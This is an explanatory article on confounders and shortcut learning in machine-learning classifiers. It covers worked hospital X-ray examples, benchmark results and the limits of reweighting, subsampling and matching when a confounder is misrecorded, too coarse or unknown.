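# Augmenting and matching data to remove known confounders, and why this fails when the bias is misspecified or unknown

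## What a confounder does to a trained model

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "sick" or "healthy" to a chest X-ray. A developer gives a learning algorithm thousands or millions of labelled examples, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its answers agree with the labels. This goes wrong when an irrelevant factor is correlated with the label in those examples. If most of the sick patients had their X-rays taken at one hospital, a model can get most of the labels right by recognising the hospital, and training reinforces this just as it would reinforce recognising the disease.

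The irrelevant factor is a confounder, and it becomes a shortcut if the trained model relies on it. The core feature, here the signs of disease in the lung, is the part of the input that should decide the label, and its relation to the label stays the same wherever the model is deployed. A natural remedy is to drop, reweight or add examples until the confounder no longer predicts the label. This requires knowing what the confounder is and measuring it properly, and most failures occur because the confounder is unknown or poorly measured.

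### Two hospitals

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A and 1,000 from hospital B, and hospital A treats far more sick patients than hospital B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 800 | 200 |
| Healthy | 200 | 800 |

Each of the four cells is a group, meaning all the examples that share the same label and the same value of the confounder. A simple rule that calls every patient at A sick and every patient at B healthy gets 1,600 of the 2,000 X-rays right, an average accuracy of 80%, without using any information about the lungs. But its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%, because it is wrong about every healthy patient at A and every sick patient at B.

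Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the model with the lowest average error on the data as they are. Split up by group, that average is

0.4 × e(sick, A) + 0.1 × e(healthy, A) + 0.1 × e(sick, B) + 0.4 × e(healthy, B),

where e is the error rate within a group and the number in front is the group's share of the data. The two groups on which the hospital rule fails completely have a fifth of the weight between them.

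Suppose there is also a core feature, a shadow on the lung that appears in 75% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones at both hospitals. A rule that uses only the shadow is right 75% of the time in every group, which makes it the better rule for almost any purpose. Ordinary training still favors the hospital rule, because that rule is right 80% of the time on average. Combining the two cues does not improve accuracy. Among the patients at A who have no shadow, 200 are sick (a quarter of 800) and 150 are healthy (three quarters of 200), so "sick" is still the better guess. At B the numbers are reversed, and "healthy" is still the better guess for patients who have a shadow. The rule with the lowest average error therefore uses only the hospital. If the proportions of sick and healthy patients at the two hospitals later swapped, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, while the shadow rule's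 would stay at 75%.

The result depends on the numbers. If the shadow were right 90% of the time, A would have 80 sick and 180 healthy patients without one, and the best rule would rely on the shadow. A confounder harms the model on cases where it predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, which in practice are often the hard cases.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing of what influences what. Letters stand for variables, and an arrow from U to Y means that changing U would change Y. Four letters are enough for the hospitals: Y for the label (sick or healthy), Z for the confounder (the hospital), X for the input (the image), and U for a common cause that nobody recorded. The arrows are

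Z ← U → Y and Z → X ← Y.

U might be the district where a patient lives. People near hospital A breathe dirtier air, so they fall ill more often, and they also go to A because it is the nearest hospital. Disease changes the image (Y → X), and so does the hospital, through its scanner and the markers its technicians place on the film (Z → X). No arrow connects Z and Y. X-raying a patient at the other hospital would change the scanner's traces but not the disease.

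A model that predicts Y from X can use two paths in this graph. The direct path, from disease to image, holds anywhere. The indirect path runs from the image to the hospital, then to the district, then to the disease, and it holds only as long as districts keep sending their patients to hospitals in the same pattern.

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause, so strictly the word should refer to U. Machine-learning papers mostly use it for Z, the factor that goes along with the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning, but the loose usage is now well established. The survey also separates associations that exist in the world from those that the sampling creates. For example, waterbirds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds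 is an accident of collection. Even a real association is spurious only relative to a task, since a developer classifying habitats would have good reason to use the water.

Experts can also disagree about which variables cause which. The survey treats a bird's characteristics as the common cause of its habitat and its label, whereas *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) treats the label as a direct cause of each shortcut. Both structures produce a correlation between bird and background, so the correlation alone cannot show which is right.

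### Real hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case close to the invented example, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn image with pneumonia ranks above a randomly drawn image without it; guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of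 Health.

The drop in performance in Indiana could have many causes, so the researchers isolated the difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between the sites. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test data from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one site as at the other, its score rose on the pooled test data but not in Indiana. That pattern is hard to explain without a shortcut, although Zech and colleagues caution that they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences between hospitals.

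Age can also be a confounder. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained a standard network to tell brain scans of people with HIV from scans of healthy controls. The patients were on average 51 years old and the controls 45, and the brain changes visibly with age. On a subset in which both classes had the same age distribution, the network detected 65.7% of the older patients but only 36.3% of the younger ones, misclassifying the rest as controls.

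Restricting the sources of training data does not reliably prevent a model from relying on confounders. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues, but models trained on one also performed well on X-rays from the same source and poorly on others.

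### Three benchmarks

Medical data rarely come with a full list of confounders, so researchers test remedies on datasets in which they know at least one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set up two that almost every later paper uses. Waterbirds has photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, and the confounder is the background. In the CelebA task, which uses photographs of celebrities, the label is hair colour and the confounder is gender, because few of the men are blond.

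*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two confounders. Each image shows an urban or country car on an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so only 0.25% of the images of each car type have both mismatched.

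On the two older benchmarks, ordinary training left a wide gap between the average and the worst group.

| Benchmark | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |

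The averages in the table are high because they weight the groups by their frequency in training. In the Waterbirds training set, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) counts 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would misclassify those 240 images and get the other 95% right. The validation images, on which developers tune their settings, have land and water in equal numbers within each type of bird. Tuning on them therefore uses knowledge of the confounder, which makes methods that claim to need no such knowledge look better than they should.

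The core features, birds in Waterbirds and hair in CelebA, are not especially hard for a model to learn. The comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA when the training procedure knows each example's group and minimises the error of the worst-performing group.

Ordinary training ends up with the shortcut partly because a label does not specify how to arrive at it. According to the 2024 survey, training also tends towards features that are simpler to learn and less noisy. Large networks can also go by the background and memorise the exceptions. The 2019 results fit that account well. In their worst group, the networks in the table classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly but misclassified at least 40% of new images. High training accuracy on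 the rare groups is therefore no evidence that a model has learned the core feature.

### Where the remedy comes from

Epidemiologists dealt with confounding long before neural networks existed. In a case-control study, they compare the histories of people with and without a disease. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, sought to explain a rise in recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. For each patient with lung cancer, they questioned another patient of the same sex and similar age who did not have the disease, so that neither age nor sex could account for a difference in smoking. The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* distinguishes this individual matching from frequency matching, in which the controls as a group have the same distribution of, for example,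 ages as the cases.

Matching training examples is only partly analogous to matching in epidemiology. Epidemiologists match in order to estimate the effect of an exposure, and in a case-control study matching alone does not achieve this. *Thrombosis after Travel* explains that selecting controls by a factor related to the exposure introduces its own bias, which the analysis must then remove. A developer who matches training examples wants a good predictor and has no later analysis to correct the bias from matching.

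Machine learning researchers apply the idea in two ways. The first is to match, drop or reweight existing examples. Discarding 600 X-rays from each of the two large hospital groups would leave 200 in every group, making label and hospital independent. This shrinks the training set, and Zhao and colleagues consider matching unsuitable for networks that need large ones. The second is to add examples, either collected from new patients or produced by a generator. Adding 600 to each of the two small groups would also make label and hospital independent, with 800 X-rays in every group.

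### What the developer knows

Both forms depend on how much is known about the confounder. In the easiest case, it is known and measured. For example, every X-ray is labeled with the correct hospital, and the hospital is the only confounder. The benchmarks mostly represent this case. Li and colleagues point out that resampling requires the confounder's value for each image, while replacing backgrounds requires only knowing that backgrounds are the problem.

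Probably more often, the confounder is known but misspecified. The hospital label may be wrong for patients transferred from another clinic. The definition may be too narrow. The networks of Zech and colleagues could also distinguish departments within Mount Sinai, and departments can differ considerably in the proportion of their patients who are ill, so equalising the hospitals would leave that cue in place. Or the developer may mistake an effect of the disease for a confounder and remove it by balancing the data.

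In the third situation, nobody knows the confounder exists. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, carry a Chinese watermark. Putting a similar watermark on all the test images cut the accuracy of one widely used network from 76.1% to 49.4%. Nobody could have balanced ImageNet for watermarks before someone noticed them. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2*, a primer for clinical researchers, states that in medicine, too, unknown or unmeasured confounders cannot be adjusted for.

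More data of the same kind would not help either. Suppose a file has two unnamed yes-or-no columns, P and Q, and P agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of cases and Q in 75%. P could be the hospital and Q the shadow on the lung, or the reverse, and the counts would be identical. Alavi, citing earlier work, states more generally that two causal models can share the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. Telling them apart requires information from outside the data.

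## Deciding what to balance, and what a wrong choice costs

Sometimes the developer learns which confounder to balance from outside information, such as a radiologist noticing that two hospitals mark their films differently. Before changing any data, the developer still has to place the hospital in a causal graph and find out how reliable the hospital records are.

### The balancing weight

Joint balancing gives every example with label y and confounder value z the weight

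P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z).

P(y) is the label's share of the data, P(z) is the confounder value's share, and P(y, z) is the share with both. The numerator is the share that would have both if label and confounder were independent. In the two-hospital example, half the patients are sick and half the X-rays come from A, so each group would hold 25% of the data. Sick patients at A make up 40%, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. Healthy patients at A make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 2.5. Both groups, of 800 and 200 patients, now count as 500, and the rule that predicts the label from the hospital is right only half the time.

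The weights do not change the images within a group, the overall share of sick patients, or each hospital's share of the data. A developer can apply them to the errors during training, or get the same effect by resampling or dropping examples, though these options reduce the sample size by different amounts. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling or reweighting, though crude, matched the best methods of the time.

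Balancing the label and the confounder separately is not enough. The two-hospital data already have equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and equal numbers from A and B. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing one variable can even skew the other. In its example, adapted here to patients, all 100 sick patients come from A, while 100 of the 300 healthy patients come from A and 200 from B. Half of all patients are from A, but if the developer gives the sick and the healthy equal total weight, A's share rises to two thirds.

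### When the label causes the input

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on four causal graphs. The simplest task was to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not, with a strip of red or blue noise covering the top of each image. In the confounded training data, 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones had a red strip. This task has the same causal graph as the hospital example, with the digit as the label and the strip as the confounder.

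The table gives the results for all four graphs. In the neutral test data, the label is independent of every added factor.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on neutral data | Worst-group accuracy on neutral data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a strip | Confounded | 94% | 72% | 38% |
| Digits with a strip | Jointly balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Helpfulness of reviews | Only the labels balanced | 66% | 56% | 9% |
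| Helpfulness of reviews | Jointly balanced | 57% | 58% | 40% |
| Digits with a strip and a cross | Balanced for the strip only | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Digits with an entangled strip | Jointly balanced | 90% | 67% | 0% |

Balancing worked well for the plain strip. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the strip's colour from the network's internal representation. The classifier was almost always right when the network had been trained on confounded data, but no better than chance when the network had been trained on balanced data.

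This success has a causal explanation. In balanced data, the inputs with label y follow the distribution

Σ_z P(x | y, z) P(z),

which mixes red and blue strips in the same proportions for both labels. Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, give the same expression for P(x | do(y)), the distribution of inputs that would result if someone set the label by intervention and left the confounder alone. So in this graph, reweighting reproduces the data of an experiment that nobody ran.

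### When the input causes the label

The second task reverses the causal direction between label and input. People read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful, so the text is a cause of the label. Schrouff and colleagues attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the" and "my", and used a hidden variable to make the ending correlate with the label.

Joint balancing made the model less dependent on the ending. Among reviews with the same label, the average gap between its predictions for the two endings fell from 0.54 to 0.06. Accuracy fell from 66% to 57%, which the researchers consider a large drop, but each model was tested on data like its own training data. On the neutral data, the balanced model did slightly better than the other. Much of the drop may come from losing a cue that the model should not have used.

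Balancing does have a drawback here, though, as an invented example shows. The example has 1,000 reviews, with 250 for each combination of writing quality and ending. Readers find 90% of the well-written reviews with ending 1 helpful, 10% of the badly written reviews with ending 2, and half of the rest.

| | Helpful | Not helpful | Total weight after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well written, ending 1 | 225 | 25 | 202 |
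| Badly written, ending 1 | 125 | 125 | 298 |
| Well written, ending 2 | 125 | 125 | 298 |
| Badly written, ending 2 | 25 | 225 | 202 |

Ending 1 has 350 helpful reviews and 150 unhelpful ones. Weighting the helpful reviews by 5/7 and the unhelpful ones by 5/3 makes each group count as 250. The well-written reviews with ending 1 then count as 225 × 5/7 + 25 × 5/3, or about 202, and the badly written ones as 298. Quality and ending were unrelated before balancing, but afterwards well-written reviews make up about 40% of the weight under ending 1 and 60% under ending 2.

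The ending also still helps predict the label once the quality is known. Among well-written reviews, 79% of the balanced weight with ending 1 is helpful, compared with 70% with ending 2. Schrouff and colleagues classify this graph as one where balancing makes the model robust to changes in the correlation, but not optimal. With the invented numbers, balancing makes the model only partly robust.

### A second factor and an entangled one

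For the third graph, the researchers added a green cross to the left or right side of the digit images and correlated its position with the label. They balanced only the strip, so a model could still use the cross as a shortcut, and worst-group accuracy on the neutral data was 56%. The cross's position also remained weakly correlated with the strip's colour, so a model that relied on the cross still treated the two colours somewhat differently.

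In the fourth graph, the confounder and the label jointly determine part of the input. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a bear's fur, whose colour depends on both the animal and its environment. In their experiment, the strip was red only if the digit was small and a separate binary factor was 0. They made this factor independent of the label, but a red strip still guaranteed a small digit. On the neutral data, where colour no longer depended on the digit, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The failing group was presumably the large digits with a red strip, since training contained none. This test is harsher than the others because it changes both the group proportions and the rule that sets the colour.

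A calculation in the same paper shows that entanglement can make predictions depend on the confounder even when that rule stays fixed and label and confounder are perfectly balanced. Let the label Y and the confounder Z be independent fair coins, and let the input X be 1 if either of them is 1. X is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, and Y is 1 in two of those three, so the best estimate of the chance that Y is 1 is 2/3 when X is 1 and 0 when X is 0. If Z is 1, X is always 1 and the estimate is always 2/3. If Z is 0, X equals Y and the estimate averages 1/3. The true chance is 1/2 in both cases, because Y is independent of Z.

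### Conditions for success

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing yields an optimal model, whose average error does not change when the correlation between label and confounder does, if two conditions hold in the original data:

- Among examples with the same confounder value, everything in the input apart from the core feature is unrelated to both the label and the core feature.
- Among examples with the same label, the core feature is unrelated to the confounder.

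The shadow is equally common among the sick at A and at B, so the two hospitals meet both conditions if the scanner at each hospital leaves the same traces on sick and healthy patients. The reviews violate the second condition, because among helpful reviews, 64% of those with ending 1 are well written (225 of 350), compared with 83% of those with ending 2 (125 of 150). The cross and the entangled strip violate the first condition.

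These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the proof applies to the model with the lowest possible error on the balanced data. An actual network may not reach that error. If its internal representation mixes the core feature with the confounder, balancing may not separate them.

### Balancing is not the same as cutting an arrow

Balancing can be thought of as deleting the arrow from the common cause to the confounder in the plain strip example, but not in the reviews. There, deleting the arrow would leave writing quality and ending unrelated, whereas balancing correlates them. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this effect in a simulation where an input and a confounder, independent of each other, both influence the label. After resampling, they found no association between label and confounder (p = 0.34) but a clear one between confounder and input (p < 0.0001).

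The difference matters when a developer combines balancing with regularization, which here means penalizing predictions during training if they vary with the confounder. For the reviews, a suitable penalty discourages any association between prediction and ending. On the original data, this can leave the information about quality intact because quality and ending are unrelated. Balancing makes them related, so the penalty also suppresses some of that information. In the experiment, models trained on the original data with a strong enough penalty had nearly the same accuracy regardless of how strongly ending and label were linked in the test data. On balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy less stable, and overall accuracy was also lower.

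For the digits, the appropriate penalty compares only images with the same label. It made little difference for the plain strip. Adding it to balanced data clearly improved accuracy on the worst group for the entangled strip, but reduced it to chance level when the cross was present. The researchers suspect that the model relied on the cross alone in that case.

A developer without a full graph can use these different reactions as a rough diagnosis, as Schrouff and colleagues did for hair colour and gender in CelebA. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the average of 84%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised both figures but did not clearly reduce the difference between the genders, so a poor representation was probably not the main problem. A penalty on the original data left worst-group accuracy at 15%. The researchers took this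 as a sign of another confounder, although no other recorded attribute correlated strongly with hair colour after balancing. The inference is indirect, and it assumes that hair colour causes the image.

### Balancing on a consequence of the label

A variable can also predict the label because the label causes it. If that variable also affects the input, it is a mediator. For example, a disease may cause a shadow that appears in the image. Balancing on the shadow can remove the signal the model should learn.

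If the developer mistakes the shadow on the lung, which is the core feature, for a scanner fault, joint balancing gives all four combinations of diagnosis and shadow the same weight. The accuracy of the shadow rule then falls from 75% to 50%. The hospital rule, which is the shortcut, is still right 80% of the time because hospital and shadow are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis.

A mediator can still be useful if the developer measures it and does not balance on it. Gowda and colleagues compare five graphs of how medical data arise, some with a biomarker that the disease changes and that affects the image. Upsampling to balance the confounder works in the three graphs where the confounder is fully recorded. It helps only partly where some of the confounding is unrecorded, and is impossible where none of it is recorded. Their alternative, causal bootstrapping, derives the resampling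 weights from the graph and can use the biomarker to compensate for the unrecorded confounder. This requires, among other things, that the confounder affect the biomarker only through the disease, so the developer again needs to know the graph.

### Balancing on a common effect

A collider is a variable that two others both influence, as S is in Y → S ← Z. It does not by itself create an association between its causes, but conditioning on it can, which is called collider bias. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, gives the standard rule that the path through a collider is blocked until someone conditions on the collider or one of its effects. According to *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016), both selecting a subset by the collider and adjusting for it statistically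 can cause this bias. Balancing the data on the collider has the same effect.

A hypothetical hospital has X-rays from 1,000 patients, whose diagnosis is unrelated to whether the X-ray came from an old or a new scanner. The hospital orders a second reading for 90% of sick patients on the old scanner, 10% of healthy patients on the new one and half of each remaining group. Second readings therefore correlate with the diagnosis, and a developer may decide to balance them. The counts are the same as in the review example, with second readings in place of helpful votes and the diagnosis in place of the ending. Before balancing, half the patients on the old scanner are sick. After balancing, sick patients make up about 40% of that group by weight, so a model can now use the scanner as a shortcut.

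Epidemiologists see the same problem in the birth-weight paradox, where grouping newborns by birth weight makes a risk factor appear to protect against death.

Data collection can condition on a collider before a developer balances anything. Chaibub Neto describes a dataset with cows photographed on French farms and camels in Middle Eastern deserts. This choice of locations correlates the animal with the landscape, and the correlation would be weaker in a dataset photographed entirely in Africa. Balancing the landscape is a reasonable remedy here because the collider is the selection itself, and the landscape is one of its causes. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) argues that such selection is a pervasive reason neural networks fail on new data. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) applies the same reasoning to text, where selection can associate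 gender with dates and places otherwise unrelated to it.

### When the records are wrong

Now suppose the developer has the right graph and the right confounder, but 10% of the hospital records are wrong in every group. Of the 800 sick patients at A, 720 are recorded correctly and 80 are recorded under B. Of the 200 at B, 180 are recorded correctly and 20 are recorded under A. The counts for healthy patients are the same with A and B swapped.

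| Recorded group | Truly at A | Truly at B | Total | Truly at A after cutting to 260 | Truly at B after cutting to 260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, recorded A | 720 | 20 | 740 | 253 | 7 |
| Sick, recorded B | 80 | 180 | 260 | 80 | 180 |
| Healthy, recorded A | 180 | 80 | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| Healthy, recorded B | 20 | 720 | 740 | 7 | 253 |

The smallest recorded group has 260 patients, so the developer randomly cuts every group to 260. Of the 740 sick patients recorded at A, 720 are truly there, so a sample of 260 contains about 253 of them. Adding the 80 sick patients wrongly recorded at B means that about 333 of the 520 remaining sick patients, or 64%, are truly at A. By symmetry, 64% of the healthy patients are truly at B. The true hospital therefore still predicts the label 64% of the time instead of 50%. A check against the records would not reveal this, because the recorded hospital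 is perfectly balanced.

Epidemiologists call what remains residual confounding. The hospital rule was originally 30 percentage points better than guessing, and after balancing on records with a 10% error rate, it is still 14 points better. If 5% of the records were wrong, the rule applied to the true hospital would be right 58% of the time, and if 20% were wrong, 72%. If half were wrong, the records would contain no information about the true hospital, and balancing on them would leave the rule's accuracy at 80%.

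Whether the remaining correlation does harm depends on how well the core feature predicts the label. The hospital is right 64% of the time and the shadow 75%, so the rule with the lowest average error uses only the shadow. A core feature that was right only 60% of the time would be a weaker cue than the hospital.

In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) derive a general formula that gives the same 64%. They also prove that, with unlimited data, subsampling and upweighting have the same worst-group accuracy, which declines smoothly to that of ordinary training as the error rate approaches one half. The proof assumes a simple linear model and errors that are equally likely in every group. Real errors may be more common in some groups than others, for example if sick patients are transferred between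 hospitals more often.

Their experiments retrained only the last layer of existing networks, and the results broadly agree with the theory. Wrong group records reduced worst-group accuracy on coloured digits, and accuracy fell more steeply on CelebA. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and can use words such as "never" as a shortcut. There, the advantage over ordinary retraining had largely disappeared at a 10% error rate. Errors hardly mattered for Waterbirds, but only because the data used for retraining were already balanced.

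Epidemiologists have known about this problem for decades. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* quotes an earlier warning that a misclassification rate of 10% can prevent adequate control of a confounder. In *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2020) simulated studies of a treatment whose true effect was 1. The recorded confounder correctly identified 90% of the people who had the characteristic and 95% of those who did not. Weighting on that record biased the estimated effect by 0.14 to 0.42, upwards or downwards depending on the scenario.

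Nab and colleagues also describe an exception. If doctors decide on treatment using the faulty record itself, controlling for the record is enough, because the true value did not influence their decision. A similar exception can arise in images when software prints a hospital's name on each film according to the record. Balancing the record then removes the printed name as a cue, even if the record is wrong, but it does not remove the traces left by the actual scanner.

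### Proxies and coarse categories

Balancing on a proxy causes the same problem as balancing on a faulty record. If the developer has only postcodes, and the postcode identifies the right hospital for 90% of the patients in every group, subsampling by postcode leaves the same 64%. CelebA's gender label has a related weakness. Schrouff and colleagues point out that it records perceived gender in two categories, and that self-reported gender would be preferable.

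A category can also be accurate but too coarse. Suppose hospital A has an emergency department with 700 sick and 50 healthy patients, and an outpatient clinic with 100 sick and 150 healthy ones. The developer balances the hospitals by keeping 200 of A's sick patients, chosen at random, and all 200 healthy ones. On average, 175 of the sick patients kept and 50 of the healthy ones come from the emergency department. Even though every hospital record is correct, a model that can recognise the department would be right for 325 of the 400 patients, or 81%, by labelling emergency patients sick and clinic patients healthy. Age groups can have the same problem. If patients are split at 50, the sick can still be older than the healthy within each group.

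## Matching, subsampling and reweighting the examples one has

A developer who has chosen a confounder to remove and has reliable records of it can often balance it using only the existing examples, by dropping, weighting or pairing them. These methods leave different amounts of usable data, and they affect large neural networks differently.

### Subsampling and reweighting

To subsample, the developer keeps a random sample from each group, equal in size to the smallest group. In the two-hospital example, the smallest groups have 200 X-rays each, so 800 of the 2,000 remain. Reweighting keeps all 2,000 and gives each example its balancing weight, 0.625 in the two large groups and 2.5 in the two small ones. Upsampling draws each example in the small groups four times as often during training as those in the large groups, which has the same effect on average.

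Weighted examples carry less information than the same number of equally weighted ones, because a few of them dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each example. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same random error, assuming that errors vary equally in every group. The weights here add up to 1,600 × 0.625 + 400 × 2.5 = 2,000, and their squares add up to 1,600 × 0.625² + 400 × 2.5² = 3,125. The effective sample size is therefore 2,000² / 3,125 = 1,280.

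By this measure, reweighting is equivalent to having 480 more images than subsampling provides. All the extra precision is in the large groups, though, because both methods have only the same 200 healthy patients at A to learn from. Idrissi and colleagues point out that both methods train faster than more elaborate ones and add no settings for the developer to tune. Subsampling takes the least computation, because each pass through the data covers only 800 images.

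### Exact and coarsened matching

Exact matching pairs each sick patient with a healthy one who has identical confounder values and discards anyone without a match. If the hospital is the only confounder, this gives 200 pairs at A and 200 at B, the same 800 images that subsampling would leave.

Matching and subsampling give different results when the smallest groups at the two hospitals differ in size. Suppose B had only 100 sick and 400 healthy patients. Matching would give 200 pairs at A and 100 at B, or 600 images, while subsampling would cut every group to 100 and leave 400 images. Either way, half the patients at each hospital are sick, so the hospital no longer predicts the label. Subsampling discards 200 more images than matching only to make the hospitals equal in size.

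Matching can also handle several confounders at once, such as hospital, sex and age. Few patients are exactly the same age, so coarsened exact matching first divides age into bands. The developer sorts the patients into cells that share a hospital, a sex and an age band, and discards any cell that contains only sick or only healthy patients. The developer then pairs or weights the remaining patients so that both classes have the same distribution over the cells. This has the advantage of letting the developer set the largest tolerable age difference in advance. However, a model can still use age as a cue within a wide band, and narrowing the bands leaves more cells without a match.

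### Empty groups and long lists of variables

Suppose hospital A had X-rayed only sick patients. The data would then contain no X-rays of healthy patients from A, and selecting or reweighting examples cannot supply them. Computing the balancing weight for healthy patients at A would require dividing by zero, subsampling would reduce every group to zero examples, and matching would discard every patient at A.

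Researchers who estimate the effects of treatments face the same limit. *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (King and Nielsen, 2019) states it as the overlap assumption, which requires a person's probability of being untreated to lie strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the person's values on the matching variables. For the X-rays, the same condition applies to the probability of being healthy.

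A nearly empty group is almost as bad. If the two large groups had 995 patients each and the two small ones 5 each, every patient in a small group would have a weight of 100. The effective sample size would be about 40, and subsampling would leave 20 patients. The ten patients in the small groups would make up half the total weight, so one wrong diagnosis among them would count as much as 199 in the large groups.

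Small groups become common as variables are added. The following figures assume 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients, and yes-or-no variables that each behave like an independent coin toss in both classes.

| Variables | Possible combinations | Sick patients with at least one exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | practically all |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

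Real variables correlate with one another, which puts more patients into the same cells. But the variables worth balancing also correlate with the disease, so sick and healthy patients tend to fall into different cells, where they can't be matched. King and Nielsen consider exact matching rarely feasible with real data.

A single variable with many values can cause the same difficulty. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical records with hundreds of rare accompanying illnesses or medications, where the rarest category the analysis needs limits the usable sample. It describes continuous confounders, such as pollution or smoking intensity, as an open problem, because some of the available methods do not extend naturally to them.

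### Nearest neighbours and the propensity score

Nearest-neighbour matching accepts partners who are similar rather than identical. The developer defines a distance over all the confounders and pairs each sick patient with the closest healthy one. Reusing healthy patients gives closer matches but repeats examples. A caliper sets the largest acceptable distance, and patients without a partner within it drop out. The method works with continuous variables, but the developer has to decide how much each confounder counts, for example whether a ten-year age difference matters more than a different scanner.

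Propensity-score matching replaces the whole list of variables with one number. To balance the classes, the developer estimates

e(z) = P(Y = 1 | Z = z),

the probability that a patient with confounder values z is sick, usually by logistic regression. At hospital A the score is 0.8 and at B it is 0.2. In studies of treatments, where the method comes from, the score is the probability of receiving the treatment.

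The method rests on a property that the statisticians Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983. Among patients with the same score, the confounders have the same distribution in both classes:

Z ⟂ Y | e(Z),

where ⟂ means "is independent of". The proof is short. For someone who knows all of a patient's confounders, the chance that the patient is sick is e(Z). For someone who knows only the score, it is the average of e(Z) over all patients with that score, which is again e(Z). Once the score is known, the individual variables therefore add nothing about the label.

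A developer with twenty confounders can thus match on a single number. The developer estimates the score, pairs each sick patient with the healthy one whose score is closest, drops pairs whose scores differ by more than the caliper, and compares the confounders of the two classes. The comparison is necessary because the property holds for the true score, and the estimate may be wrong. If the confounders still differ, the developer changes the model for the score and starts again.

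### King and Nielsen's objection

Two patients can have the same propensity score but differ in the variables used to compute it. If age and smoking both raise the risk of disease, a 70-year-old who never smoked and a 50-year-old smoker may both have a score of 0.5. King and Nielsen compare propensity-score matching to an experiment that assigns everyone to treatment by coin toss, so that the two groups are alike only on average. Matching on the variables themselves is closer to a blocked experiment, which removes differences that coin tosses leave to chance by first putting similar people into blocks and then randomising within each block.

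They also describe a paradox in which pruning to improve balance can leave it worse than in the original data. Once the remaining patients all have similar scores, the score no longer identifies the poor matches, so further pruning is close to random. Random pruning makes chance differences larger. For a variable with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two classes typically differ by about 0.045 by chance alone with 1,000 in each class, and by about 0.14 with 100 in each. As balance worsens, the estimated effect depends more on the choice of statistical model, and the researcher can choose the model after seeing the results.

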